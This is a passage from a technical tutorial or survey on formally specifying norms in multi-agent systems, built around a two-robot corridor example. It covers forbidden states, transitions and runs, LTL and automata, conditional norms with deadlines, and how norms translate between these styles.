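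The more serious limitation is that an action-based norm cannot take into account what happened before the current state. Suppose B may wait before the corridor for three steps but no longer. B's fourth wait in the start state is the same step from the same state as its first, so a norm must forbid both or neither. The remedy is again to add a fact to the state, here a counter that runs from 0 to 3 while B is before the corridor. This turns three of the nine states into twelve, for a total of 18, and the norm can then forbid B to wait when the counter is at 3.

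Sergot runs into the same difficulty with an auction in which three invalid bids are acceptable but a fourth is not. His rules can refer only to states and transitions at most one step apart. Extra facts can record older events, but he warns that adding them increases the number of states exponentially and tends to make the specification obscure. Kulicki and colleagues note that colouring whole runs, rather than single transitions, would be more precise.

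## Writing a norm as a set of forbidden runs

The fourth invalid bid in Sergot's auction is a violation only because three others came before it. Other norms concern order (the robot that arrives first must go first) or delay (a robot must leave the corridor soon after entering it). A designer can handle such norms by adding counters and other records to the states, or can leave the states unchanged and forbid whole runs.

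An LTL formula or an automaton can give a finite description of a set of forbidden runs. An automaton is a machine that reads a run state by state and whose only memory is its own current state, one of finitely many. No LTL formula can express the rule that B may enter only after an even number of steps. An automaton for this rule alternates between the states "even" and "odd", and moves to a third state, "violation", if B enters after an odd number of steps.

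Some norms, such as the norm that B must eventually get past, depend on what happens over an endless run. A Büchi automaton can represent these. Some of its states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading that run. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula, as Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) note in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. Automata can describe more norms than LTL can, though most people probably find them harder to read. Automata still cannot describe every norm, because the corridor has more sets of runs than there are finite descriptions.

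A third kind of description is a rule with a fixed structure whose parts the designer fills in. The best-known rules of this kind are conditional norms with deadlines.

### Conditional norms with deadlines

Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), build on work by Tinnemeier and colleagues and write a conditional norm as a tuple with four parts:

(cond, O(φ), d, san) for an obligation, or (cond, P(φ), d, san) for a prohibition.

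Here cond is the condition that activates the norm, φ is what must or must not become true, d is the deadline, and san is the sanction, a fact that becomes true when an agent breaks the norm. cond, φ and d are combinations of basic facts about the current state, such as inA ∧ ¬inB. To regiment a norm, the designer uses a special sanction, san⊥, and the definitions remove every run on which san⊥ would become true.

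A conditional norm goes through these stages:

- **Switched on.** The norm comes into force in any state where cond is true. It stays in force even if cond becomes false again.
- **Met.** An agent meets an obligation if φ becomes true no later than d. It meets a prohibition if d becomes true no later than φ.
- **Broken.** An agent breaks an obligation if d becomes true while φ is still outstanding. It breaks a prohibition if φ becomes true before d.
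- **Cancelled.** The norm lapses in the state after the one in which the agent met or broke it, unless cond is true there and switches it on again.

To define a violation exactly, the designer needs two more temporal operators, which refer to the past. X⁻¹ φ ("previous") is true if there is a previous position on the run and φ is true there. φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ is true now or was true at some earlier position, and φ has been true at every later position up to and including the current one. A state on a run violates the obligation if this formula is true there:

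d ∧ ¬φ ∧ (cond ∨ X⁻¹((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)))

It violates the prohibition if this formula is true there:

φ ∧ ¬d ∧ (cond ∨ X⁻¹((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)))

The beginning of each formula describes the breach. For the obligation, the deadline d has arrived and φ is false, while for the prohibition, φ is true and the deadline has not arrived. The long bracket, which is the same in both formulas, requires the norm to be in force, meaning that the condition is true now, or that it was true earlier and neither φ nor d has been true from then until the previous state.

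These formulas follow the 2018 survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. The 2013 paper omits X⁻¹, and a designer should not copy that version. Without X⁻¹, the "since" part of the obligation formula requires d to be false in the same state where its beginning requires d to be true. The formula would then detect only violations in which the condition is true in that state. The prohibition formula has the same problem with φ.

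### A timeline for the corridor

Suppose a lamp over the corridor flashes red to reserve it for B and green to release it again. Each flash lasts for one state. The designer writes two norms:

- (red, P(inA), green, fineA): after a red flash, A must not be in the corridor until the lamp flashes green.
- (red, O(pastB), green, fineB): after a red flash, B must be past the corridor by the time the lamp flashes green.

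On the following run, both robots break their norms:

| Position | A | B | Lamp | Prohibition on A | Obligation on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | before | before | – | off | off |
| 1 | before | before | red | on | on |
| 2 | before | before | – | on | on |
| 3 | before | in | – | on | on |
| 4 | in | in | – | broken, fineA | on |
| 5 | in | in | – | off | on |
| 6 | past | in | green | off | broken, fineB |
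| 7 | past | past | – | off | off |

At position 4, A is in the corridor and the lamp is not green, so the first part of the prohibition formula is true. The long bracket is also true, because the lamp flashed red at position 1 and, until position 3, A stayed out and the lamp did not flash green. At position 6, the lamp flashes green while B is still in the corridor, so B breaks its obligation even though it gets past one step later.

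Positions 4 and 5 are the same state, with both robots in the corridor and the lamp dark. Only position 4 is a violation, because the prohibition ended when A broke it there and no new red flash has switched it back on. If the lamp had never flashed red, neither position would be a violation. To tell whether a state violates a conditional norm, we therefore need to know the path that led to it.

Both formulas use only past operators, so whether a state is a violation depends only on the history up to that state. A violation therefore counts only when it happens, even if it was certain earlier. If B were still before the corridor at position 5, it could not be past the corridor at position 6, but it would not break its obligation until the green flash.

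Definitions differ on what happens when φ and d become true together. Under the formulas above, A would have complied if it had waited and entered at position 6. Under the definition in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021), it would have broken the prohibition, because a deadline ends a prohibition only if it comes strictly before the forbidden state. A designer who writes "until the green flash" should specify whether the flash is included.

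A deadline can also be an amount of time. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) lets an action activate a norm and counts the deadline from the end of that action. In its earthquake example, rescuers must not build a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks. The norm could forbid starting the work in that period, or forbid only work that both starts and finishes in it. Building a shelter takes four time units, so nobody could break the norm on the second reading.

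### Norms written directly in LTL

Some norms do not fit the tuple. Suppose a robot may pause in the corridor at most once, where a pause is a step in which the robot stays in the corridor. For A, the formula for the runs that comply is

G((inA ∧ X inA) → X G ¬(inA ∧ X inA)).

The formula means that if A pauses at one position, it never pauses at a later one. The formula for B is the same, with B's facts in place of A's. On the timeline above, A pauses once, which is allowed. B pauses three times and has broken the norm by position 5.

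The designer could use a shorter formula, G ¬(inA ∧ X inA ∧ X X inA), which forbids A from being in the corridor for three successive states. The two formulas are equivalent only as long as the robots cannot reverse. If they could, A could leave the corridor and come back, and the shorter formula would allow one pause on every visit.

No conditional norm over the same facts can express the one-pause norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that conditional norms cannot distinguish the history (s₁, s₂, s₃) from (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃), which differs only in that the system stays in s₁ for an extra step. Whether an agent breaks a conditional norm depends on which states occur and in what order, but not on how long the system stays in each, so a conditional norm treats one pause and two the same way. To use a conditional norm here, the designer would have to add a counter to the states.

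Another norm that is easy to write directly in LTL is that each robot eventually gets past:

F pastA ∧ F pastB.

This norm has no deadline, so a robot may wait for a million steps and still comply.

### Safety and liveness

The one-pause norm is a safety norm, which means that every violation shows in some finite history. Once A has paused twice, nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. The norm that each robot eventually gets past is a liveness norm, which means that no finite history can violate it, so a monitor can never report a violation with certainty.

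The classification depends on the model as well as the formula. In Bench-Capon's version of the example, the robots crash if they meet, and neither can ever get past afterwards. A finite history can therefore break the norm that each robot eventually gets past, so the same formula no longer expresses a liveness norm.

All conditional norms are safety norms, because a violation always happens at a particular position and depends only on the history up to that position. According to the survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, safety properties can take the form G φ, where φ refers only to the present and the past. A conditional norm has this form when φ is the negation of its violation formula.

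Some norms are neither safety nor liveness norms. One example is beforeA U pastB, which keeps A out until B is past. A violation is detectable as soon as A enters too early. The robots also violate the norm if they both wait forever, but no finite history shows this. The designer may prefer to split the norm into two, one that forbids A to enter before B is past and one that requires B to get past eventually, so that it's clear which part a monitor can check.

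A deadline turns the liveness norm into a safety norm. Suppose B must be past after six steps at the latest. Since B stays past once it gets there, the designer only has to look at position 6:

X X X X X X pastB.

On the timeline above, B breaks this norm because it is still in the corridor at position 6, even though it gets past at position 7 and so satisfies F pastB. The deadline makes the norm stricter, but it also makes every violation visible after six steps.

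This works only if the deadline is certain to arrive. The lamp's obligation on B has a deadline, but if the lamp never flashes green, B can wait forever without violating the obligation. It is therefore safer to set a deadline by a count of steps than by an event.

A deadline is also safer if the agent cannot bring it about itself. If A could control the lamp, it could flash it green to end the prohibition, then drive in without a violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a related problem called norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games its norms, for example by making them inapplicable.

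### Common mistakes

Forbidden runs are the most expressive of the three styles, since a run contains its states, its transitions and their order. They are also the easiest to get wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand LTL in four rounds of surveys, three with students on a logic course and one with 29 researchers with some knowledge of LTL. Translating from English into LTL caused the most errors, and the researchers made errors similar to the students'. The project began after two of its authors attended a talk on robot planning in which the introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

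A missing deadline is perhaps the most common problem, since everyday language often leaves deadlines out. It shows when a monitor never reports anything, even though an agent has plainly neglected its duty. With conditional norms, the designer has to put something in the deadline's place, and the effect of "always true" or "never true" is easy to confuse:

| | Deadline always true | Deadline never true |
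|---|---|---|
| Obligation | due immediately | impossible to break |
| Prohibition | impossible to break | lasts until someone breaks it |

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a speed limit as a prohibition whose deadline is always true, and take this to mean that the limit always applies. This is not an error in their paper, because they leave the definition of a violation open. But a designer who combined their tuple with the violation formula above would get a speed limit that nobody could break. With that formula, the deadline should be a condition that is never true.

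Another of their norms obliges cars on a road to drive below 50 km/h, with leaving the road as the deadline. They intend cars to stay below 50 the whole way, but under the violation formula an obligation requires only that φ become true by the deadline. A driver could therefore speed along most of the road and slow down just before the end. A norm meant to keep something true should prohibit the opposite, which here means forbidding speeds of 50 km/h or more until the car has left the road.

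The difference between obligations and prohibitions also matters when someone revises a norm. A later deadline relaxes an obligation, because the agent has more time to comply, but it tightens a prohibition, which now lasts longer.

An unclear trigger is harder to spot. Greenman and colleagues used a sentence of this form in their study: if one thing is ever true, another must always be true. For the corridor, this could be "if B is ever in the corridor, A must always stay out of it". A word-for-word translation gives

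F inB → G ¬inA.

"Always" now also covers the time before B enters. If A passes through the corridor and B enters an hour later, B's entry makes A's earlier trip a violation. If the designer meant that A must stay out from the moment B enters, the right formula is G(inB → G ¬inA). A sign of this mistake is that an agent violates the norm because of something it did before the norm should have applied.

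A norm can also be triggered again while it is still pending. The framework of Alechina and colleagues allows only one pending instance of each norm. This is harmless for the lamp, since a second red flash before the green one adds nothing to what B has to do. But suppose a robot must deliver a box before the end of the shift whenever an order comes in. If two orders arrive before the first delivery, a single delivery meets the obligation, and the second customer gets nothing. This mistake shows up as fewer recorded violations than complaints.

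Time limits make this worse, because each trigger may set its own deadline. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) uses the rule that a person who tests positive for Covid-19 must not leave the house for the next 15 days. If the person tests positive again on day 10, a system that keeps only the first instance would end the restriction ten days too early. The framework avoids this by creating a separate duty each time an event activates the norm. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that their logic does not allow two obligations with different deadlines at the same time.

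Permissions are a further source of mistakes. Suppose A may enter the corridor unless B is in it. A designer might write G((beforeA ∧ ¬inB) → X inA). This formula forces A to enter as soon as B is not in the corridor, and it does not forbid anything while B is there. The norm should instead forbid A to enter when B is in the corridor:

G((beforeA ∧ inB) → ¬X inA).

The permission needs no formula of its own.

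The survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* finds a similar mistake in an argument that LTL is unsuitable for real-life norms. Under the privacy rules used in the argument, nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorisation, and nobody may collect medical information unless collecting personal information is permitted. The argument's formulas expressed "permitted" as "will eventually happen", so they accepted a run on which someone collects both kinds of information without authorisation.

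The survey solves this by describing the violating runs directly. In these runs, someone without authorisation either collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it. The survey adds that a real rule would set a time limit for destroying the information.

### Getting norms from text and from examples

Because people find LTL difficult, researchers have tried using language models to write the formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models and checked the resulting 450 formulas by hand. The models were right on the first attempt in 63 to 83 per cent of cases. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, and another common one was writing a formula that some violating runs satisfy.

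The hardest requirement was to permit a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17 per cent of first attempts were right. A typical formula covered what happens when neither condition holds but did not constrain the cases in which the override should be forbidden. This is much the same mistake as in the example of A's permission to enter.

Bayat and colleagues generated 1,475 longer formulas, mostly at random, and described each in English in four ways. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recovered an equivalent formula in 69 per cent of cases when it saw a few examples first. Success fell as the formulas grew longer and had more nested temporal operators. Newer models have appeared since both studies, so these figures probably understate what is possible now. Random formulas may also be stranger than the norms a designer would want.

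Better models will not remove the problem entirely, because some sentences have more than one reasonable translation. *LTLGuard* (2026), which helps small language models write LTL, lists ambiguous requirements for which its formula differed from the expected one. Someone has to decide what the norm should mean. Bayat and colleagues therefore translate each formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before the system uses it. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that constrains language-model agents when they use tools, links every temporal requirement to its source sentence in the manual. If an agent's action conflicts with a requirement, the feedback can include that sentence. The link also seems useful for the designer, who can compare the requirement with its source.

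A designer without a text to start from may still have records of how the system behaved. Dell'Anna and colleagues take a finite set of histories, each labelled by whether it met the designer's objective, and look for a conditional norm that all the bad histories violate and none of the good ones do. This could help when agents don't directly control whether the objective is met. For example, if collisions in the data always happen at high speed, that suggests a speed limit.

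Such a norm does not always exist. For example, none exists for the two histories that differ only by a repeated state. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The same is true of finding the smallest change to an existing prohibition that makes it fit the data.

Norms can also be learned from the behaviour of agents that already follow them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), the norms to be learned include prohibitions that always apply and obligations with a time limit, such as paying a cleaner within 30 steps. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys the larger literature on learning LTL formulas in general. Recent papers include *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications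 through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). Queries seem especially promising for norms, because a designer who is unsure about a formula can often still say whether a particular run should count as a violation.

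## Translating norms between the three styles

A designer sometimes needs to restate a norm in a different style. For example, the norm may concern whole runs, while the software that controls the robots can block single actions but keeps no record of past ones. A translation should leave the violating runs unchanged, so two norms are equivalent on a model if exactly the same runs violate both. A run violates a state-based norm if it visits a forbidden state, and an action-based norm if it uses a forbidden transition.

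### From states to transitions to runs

Forbidding the state (in, in) is equivalent to forbidding the four transitions into it. The robots start in a different state, so a run reaches (in, in) exactly when it uses one of these transitions.

The same translation works for any set of forbidden states, provided that the norm permits the start state. Suppose a norm forbids the start state, (before, before), so that every run violates it immediately. The only transition into that state is the one in which both robots stay, so a run in which a robot sets off at once doesn't violate the translated norm. The designer can solve this by adding a new start state with a single transition to the old one.

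Forbidding a transition is in turn equivalent to forbidding every run that uses it. For the norm that the robots must not enter together, the violating runs are those that satisfy

F(beforeA ∧ beforeB ∧ X(inA ∧ inB)).

If rolling and sprinting are separate transitions between the same two states, the runs must record actions too.

Equivalent norms can lead to different sanctions. Suppose the robots meet in the corridor and stay there together for four more steps. They visit (in, in) five times and use a forbidden transition five times, once to get there and four times to stay. If the designer forbids only the three transitions that lead into (in, in) from another state, the same runs violate the norm, since the robots cannot stay in (in, in) without first getting there, but this run now contains one violation instead of five. A set of forbidden runs gives even less detail, because it classes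 the whole run as a violation without identifying a time or a culprit. So it seems wise to keep the original norm if the fines depend on it.

### Why the reverse can fail

The norm that the robots must not enter together has no state-based version in the nine-state corridor. To prove this, compare a run that violates the norm with one that complies:

- Violating: (before, before), (in, in), (past, past), (past, past), …
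- Compliant: (before, before), (in, before), (in, in), (past, past), (past, past), …

A state-based version would have to forbid at least one state on the first run. The second run, on which B joins A in the corridor, also visits every state on the first run, so it would violate the new norm although it complies with the original.

A similar argument shows that the norm of at most one pause per robot has no action-based version. Let B wait before the corridor forever while A passes through, pausing once on one run and twice on another:

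- Compliant: (before, before), (in, before), (in, before), (past, before), (past, before), …
- Violating: (before, before), (in, before), (in, before), (in, before), (past, before), (past, before), …

The two runs use the same four transitions, but the second uses one of them, the step in which A pauses, one more time than the first. Any set of forbidden transitions therefore rules out both runs or neither. The runs also visit the same states, so the norm has no state-based version either.

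A state-based version of a norm cannot forbid any state that a compliant run visits, so one exists exactly when every violating run visits at least one state that no compliant run visits. The ban on entering together has no state-based version, because its compliant runs between them visit all nine states. The test for an action-based version is the same, with transitions in place of states. The one-pause norm has no action-based version, because its compliant runs between them use all 25 transitions.

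The test sometimes yields a simple version of a norm that looks complicated. The norm adapted from Bulling and colleagues combines the priority rule with a ban on both robots being in the corridor. It is equivalent to forbidding just two states, (in, before) and (in, in). The robots can reach (in, before) only if A enters while both are waiting, which breaks the priority rule. The rule's other forbidden transition leads to (in, in), which the norm forbids anyway.

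This equivalence holds only for the current model. If the robots had a reverse gear, B could enter the corridor and back out just as A drove in. The original norm permits this, since the robots were not both waiting when A entered and were never in the corridor together, but the two-state version forbids it. A designer who changes the model therefore has to check the translation again.

### Adding memory to the states

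The one-pause norm has no action-based version because the state (in, before) does not record whether A has already paused. The designer can fix this by splitting "in" into two values, "in, not yet paused" and "in, has paused". Each robot then has four possible values instead of three, so the corridor has 4 × 4 = 16 states.

Each robot now has seven moves, so the two robots together have 7 × 7 = 49 transitions. The norm forbids a robot that has paused from staying in the corridor. Robot A stays in seven of the transitions and robot B stays in seven. Both stay in one of these, so the norm forbids 13 transitions in total. The norm is reasonable in the sense of Ågotnes and colleagues, since every state still has a permitted transition out of it.

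The larger model doesn't change what the robots can do. Their history determines the extra values, so each run of the nine-state corridor corresponds to exactly one run of the larger model.

For a state-based version, the designer can add a third value, "in, has paused twice". This makes 5 × 5 = 25 states, and the norm forbids the nine in which at least one robot has that value.

Any action-based norm becomes state-based if each state records the last transition, because every forbidden transition then becomes a forbidden state. The corridor then has 26 states, one for each of the 25 transitions and one for the start. A particular norm often needs far fewer states. To forbid the robots to enter together, we only need to split (in, in) into two states, according to whether the robots have just entered together, which gives ten states in total.

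If the designer writes norms as formulas, the new states also need new facts. The two copies of (in, in) have the same robot positions and the same possible futures, so without a new fact no formula about the present or future can tell them apart. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) compare laws that list states with laws that pick them out by formulas. Only the first can ban an action in one of two indistinguishable states and allow it in the other. They remove this difference by giving every state its own label. This works for any finite model, though a law written with such labels probably has to be rewritten whenever the model changes. In the corridor, a single new fact, "just entered together", is enough.

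The memory can also belong to the norm instead of the system. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues argue that it is generally unreasonable to expect the environment to record the whole history. They define a norm as a Mealy machine, a finite machine that reads each state of the system and outputs the actions that are currently illegal for each agent. One of their example machines has three states and forbids an agent from performing an action once a given fact has been true twice.

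A two-state machine for each robot is enough for the one-pause norm. The machine moves to its second state after it first reads a state in which the robot is in the corridor, and from then on it forbids the robot to stay there. Two such machines and the nine-state corridor give 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 combinations. Only 16 can occur, and these match the 16 states above.

Some norms need unbounded memory. Suppose A must not pause in the corridor more often than it has waited outside. This is a safety norm, but A can wait outside any number of times, so a finite set of values cannot record the count.

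### Why memory does not help with liveness norms

The norm that B must eventually get past cannot be expressed by forbidding states or transitions, even if the model is enlarged with unlimited memory. The run on which both robots wait forever violates this norm, so an equivalent norm would have to forbid some state or transition that the run reaches after a finite number of steps. At that point, B could still set off and get past. The run on which B does so complies with the original norm, but the new norm would rule it out because it has already passed through the forbidden state or transition.

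*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) proves a related result about guards, mechanisms that restrict which next states are allowed after each history. In its example, a system can stay in its first state or move to a second, where it remains, and the norm requires it to reach the second eventually. A guard that always allows waiting also allows the system to wait forever. If the guard cuts off waiting after some number of steps, it rules out compliant runs that wait one step longer. So no guard allows exactly the compliant runs, even with access to the whole history. For safety norms, such a guard exists whenever compliance is possible.

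A designer who needs forbidden states or transitions must therefore replace the liveness norm with a stricter one, such as one requiring B to be past after six steps. Otherwise, the designer can keep a condition on infinite runs, for instance as a Büchi automaton.

### Norms that take turns

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, give an example in which a norm without memory cannot secure the designer's objectives. A producer makes one item at a time for two consumers. Each consumer requests an item, and as soon as it receives one it requests another. There are two objectives:

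- Whenever a consumer has an open request, it remains possible for the producer to meet it eventually.
- Whenever a consumer has an open request, the producer does eventually meet it.

Suppose both consumers have open requests. A fixed norm can forbid the producer from serving the first consumer, forbid it from serving the second, or leave it free to choose. It can't forbid both, since the producer must have a permitted action. Under either ban, one consumer never receives anything, so both objectives fail. Without a ban, the first objective holds, but the second fails because the producer may serve the same consumer every time.

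The solution is a norm that keeps track of which consumer's turn it is, forbids the producer to leave that consumer out, and passes the turn on after each round. Both objectives then hold. Huang and colleagues also describe a version with a queue, in which the producer serves requests in the order they arrive.

A dynamic normative system is a tuple (Q, δₙ, δᵤ, q₀). Q is a set of normative states, which are the norm's memory, and q₀ is the initial one. The function δₙ gives the joint actions that the norm forbids for each pair of system state and normative state. The function δᵤ determines the next normative state from the current one and the new system state. A fixed norm is the special case in which Q has only one element.

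The rotating norm is stricter than the second objective, which is a liveness property. It forbids the producer to serve the first consumer twice and then the second twice, even though repeating that pattern forever would also meet every request. Because the norm is not a translation of the objective, it does not contradict the result that memory does not help with liveness. A norm only has to secure the objective, and often a stricter norm can do so when no equivalent one exists.

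Memory makes suitable norms harder to find. According to Huang and colleagues, deciding whether a fixed norm can secure a given objective is NP-complete. For dynamic norms, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system and the objective. The norms' sizes help explain the difference, since a fixed norm is a list of forbidden actions no larger than the system's description, while a dynamic norm may need exponentially many normative states.

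The objectives in these results are formulas about possible runs. For more complex objectives about what groups of agents can achieve, Alechina and colleagues give an upper bound of (k + 1)-fold exponential time, where k is how many times the objective alternates between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". Typically, k is 1 or 2. These results cover the worst case, and a designer may still find a norm for a small system by hand, as with the two consumers.

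Finding the norm with the lowest cost adds another complication. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025) assigns costs to banning actions. These costs can represent the expense of enforcement or the loss to the agents. Finding a norm with a limit on the cost of any single step is no harder than finding an arbitrary dynamic norm. But minimising the average cost over an infinite run can require infinite memory, so there may be no finite norm with the lowest cost. For a restricted class of objectives, a designer can get as close to the minimum as desired.

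Agents also need to know the current state of the norm's memory to comply. Huang and colleagues consider a newcomer that knows the producer follows either the rotation or the queue but not which. If all consumers want the same item, the newcomer may see the same sequence of events under both norms. It may be able to tell the norms apart if it can cancel a request and make it again, since that changes its place in the queue. If the designer controls the environment, it is simpler to display the memory. At a road junction, a traffic light shows drivers whose turn it is, so they do not need to remember earlier turns.

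### Violations that last until a repair

So far, the extra memory has helped to detect violations. It can also record that an earlier violation is still outstanding. Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change*, use it in this way to describe how a system changes when a designer adds a norm. They write state-based and action-based norms as

(φ, +v, Act_R) and (Act_T, φ, +v, Act_R).

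Here v is a violation atom, Act_T is a set of trigger actions and Act_R is a set of repair actions. The state-based norm makes v true wherever φ is true until an agent performs a repair action. The action-based norm does the same, but only after an agent performs a trigger action. For example, a traveller who enters a train station without checking in could be in violation until they leave.

The logic uses an active and a repaired copy of each state, and adds v only to the active copies where φ is true. Under an action-based norm, the system starts in a repaired copy. A trigger action moves it to an active copy, and a repair action moves it back. An action that is both counts as a trigger.

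With a state-based norm, the system starts in one of the active copies, and a repair permanently deactivates the norm. The repair can come before any violation, so a traveller who buys a subscription before first entering the station never violates a norm that requires one.

Suppose the trigger in the corridor is both robots entering together, the repair is either robot leaving, and φ is always true. The translation expresses this norm about an action as a set of marked states. The nine states become 18, of which only ten are reachable: the nine repaired copies and the active copy of (in, in). If the robots enter together, they are in violation until one leaves. If one enters when the other is already inside, they end up in the same positions without a violation.

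Each new norm doubles the number of states, so ten norms multiply it by 1,024 before the designer removes any unreachable ones. The designer does not always have to build the copied states, because Knobbout and colleagues give rules that turn any formula of their logic about the system after a norm change into an equivalent formula about the system before the change.

The order in which a designer adds norms can matter. Suppose one norm makes the atom v true everywhere and another makes the atom v′ true wherever v is true. Adding them in this order makes v′ true everywhere. In the opposite order, the norm for v′ adds it only to states where v was already true, and making v true elsewhere later does not make v′ true there.

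### Requirements that no set of runs can express

Some requirements concern what agents could do, not only what they actually do. An example is that a way out must always remain open, so that at every moment both robots could still get past the corridor. LTL cannot express this, but computation tree logic (CTL) can. It combines the temporal operators with A, for "on every run from here", and E, for "on some run from here":

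AG EF (pastA ∧ pastB).

The corridor satisfies this formula, since the robots can reach (past, past) from every state. In one of its runs, both robots wait forever, although they could leave at any point. If both motors fail before the start, the robots can only wait. This broken system has just one run, the same one in which both robots wait forever, but now they can't reach (past, past).

No set of forbidden runs can express the requirement. The set could not contain the endless wait, because the working corridor has that run and meets the requirement. But without that run in the set, the broken system would also be classed as meeting the requirement, and it does not. The same run can therefore be acceptable in one system and unacceptable in another, depending on which other runs are possible.

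Regimenting a norm removes transitions from the system. As long as the system can still continue, this cannot make it break a norm about runs that it previously satisfied, but it can remove the last path out of a state. A designer who requires such a path to exist should therefore check that requirement again after regimenting each norm.

The first objective of Huang and colleagues is also of this kind, since it requires only that the producer could still meet each request. Another kind of requirement concerns what agents can achieve regardless of what others do. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, ambulances must be able to park in their designated places at a hospital, and the designer can ensure this by forbidding everyone else to park there. The designer also wants to prevent a group of young offenders from being able to organise a road race. Forbidding everyone to drive fast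 would prevent the race, but it would also stop the ambulances from driving fast, so the ban should apply only to the group.

Other requirements compare runs. Suppose B sometimes carries valuable cargo, and A must behave the same way whether or not it does, so that an onlooker cannot tell. In one run B has valuable cargo and A waits, and in another B has ordinary cargo and A enters at once. A system with only one of these runs meets the requirement, whichever run it is, so a set of forbidden runs would have to permit both. But a system with both runs breaks the requirement, because A's behaviour reveals which cargo B has.

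Computer scientists call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A stricter norm on runs can sometimes guarantee them. For example, if A always waits until B has passed, A's decision to enter no longer depends on the cargo, but A may have to wait forever if B never moves.

The table compares the styles on the corridor examples. "With memory" means the norm has an equivalent version once the designer adds suitable facts to the states.

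| Norm or requirement | Forbidden states | Forbidden transitions | Forbidden runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots are never both in the corridor | yes | yes | yes |
| The robots never enter together | with memory | yes | yes |
| Each robot pauses at most once | with memory | with memory | yes |
| B is past after six steps | with memory | with memory | yes |
| B eventually gets past | no | no | yes |
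| A way out always remains open | no | no | no |
| A's behaviour does not reveal B's cargo | no | no | no |

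## Defining compliance as the absence of violation

In all three styles the designer specifies the violations, and whatever remains complies. If S is the set of states, R the set of transitions and Σ the set of runs, the definitions are:

| Style | The norm forbids | These comply |
|---|---|---|
| State-based | S_bad ⊆ S | the states in S \ S_bad |
| Action-based | R_bad ⊆ R | the transitions in R \ R_bad |
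| Behaviour-based | Σ_bad ⊆ Σ | the runs in Σ \ Σ_bad |

Bulling and colleagues define a norm by its good runs instead of its bad ones. This gives the same norms on a given model but changes how a designer combines them. A run complies with several norms only if it stays out of every violation set, so the designer joins formulas for bad runs with "or" and formulas for good runs with "and". It is easy to join violation formulas with "and" by mistake, and the combined formula then describes only the runs that break every norm at once.

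Under this definition, every complete run either complies with the norm or violates it, but a system as a whole may do neither. The corridor satisfies neither F pastB nor its negation, G ¬pastB, because B gets past on some runs and not on others. A monitor that has seen only a history may also be unable to tell yet whether the run will comply.

Negating a norm's formula doesn't cancel the obligation. The negation of F pastB is G ¬pastB, which means that pastB never holds. This describes B's behaviour. It doesn't mean that B is free to stay where it is, which would be a claim about the norms.

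### What complies by default

Which behaviour complies depends on the model. Giving A and B a reverse gear increases the corridor's transitions from 25 to 49. If the designer listed the four forbidden transitions into (in, in), all 24 new transitions comply, but if the designer listed the 21 permitted ones, all 24 are violations, even when B backs out to let A through. The two lists give the same norm in the old model but very different norms in the new one. A formula also picks out different runs in different models, so Bulling and colleagues define a formula's norm relative to a model.

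It can also happen that nothing complies. Consider these norms:

- A must not enter until B is past.
- B must not enter until A is past.
- A must get past eventually.

The robots can comply with any two of the three norms, but no run complies with all three. Every run therefore violates the set as a whole, so the designer learns nothing from that result about how the robots behaved. The definition allows this because the set of good runs can be empty, so the designer has to check separately whether any run complies with all the norms.

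The most common surprise is probably that agents comply with norms that never applied to them. In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, by Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, a state complies with a conditional obligation if the condition is false or the agent has done what the obligation requires. Suppose the corridor's lamp flashes red on 10 runs out of 100, and A breaks the resulting prohibition on five of those 10. A's compliance rate is 95 per cent over all runs but 50 per cent over the runs on which the prohibition came into force. A designer who wants to know whether a norm works should look at the second figure.

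The difference also matters for agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. If such an agent earns a reward for complying with a norm, it may prolong a run to keep collecting rewards while the norm is not in force. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, avoid this by penalising violations instead. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use the same approach for agents that play Pac-Man.

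### Violating states, violating runs and responsible agents

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni define violation for both states and runs. If p is obligatory whenever q is true, a state violates the obligation when q is true and p is false. A run violates it when at least one of its states does, even if all the others comply.

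This definition suits obligations that apply at every moment, but it does not cover liveness norms, such as one requiring that B eventually get past.

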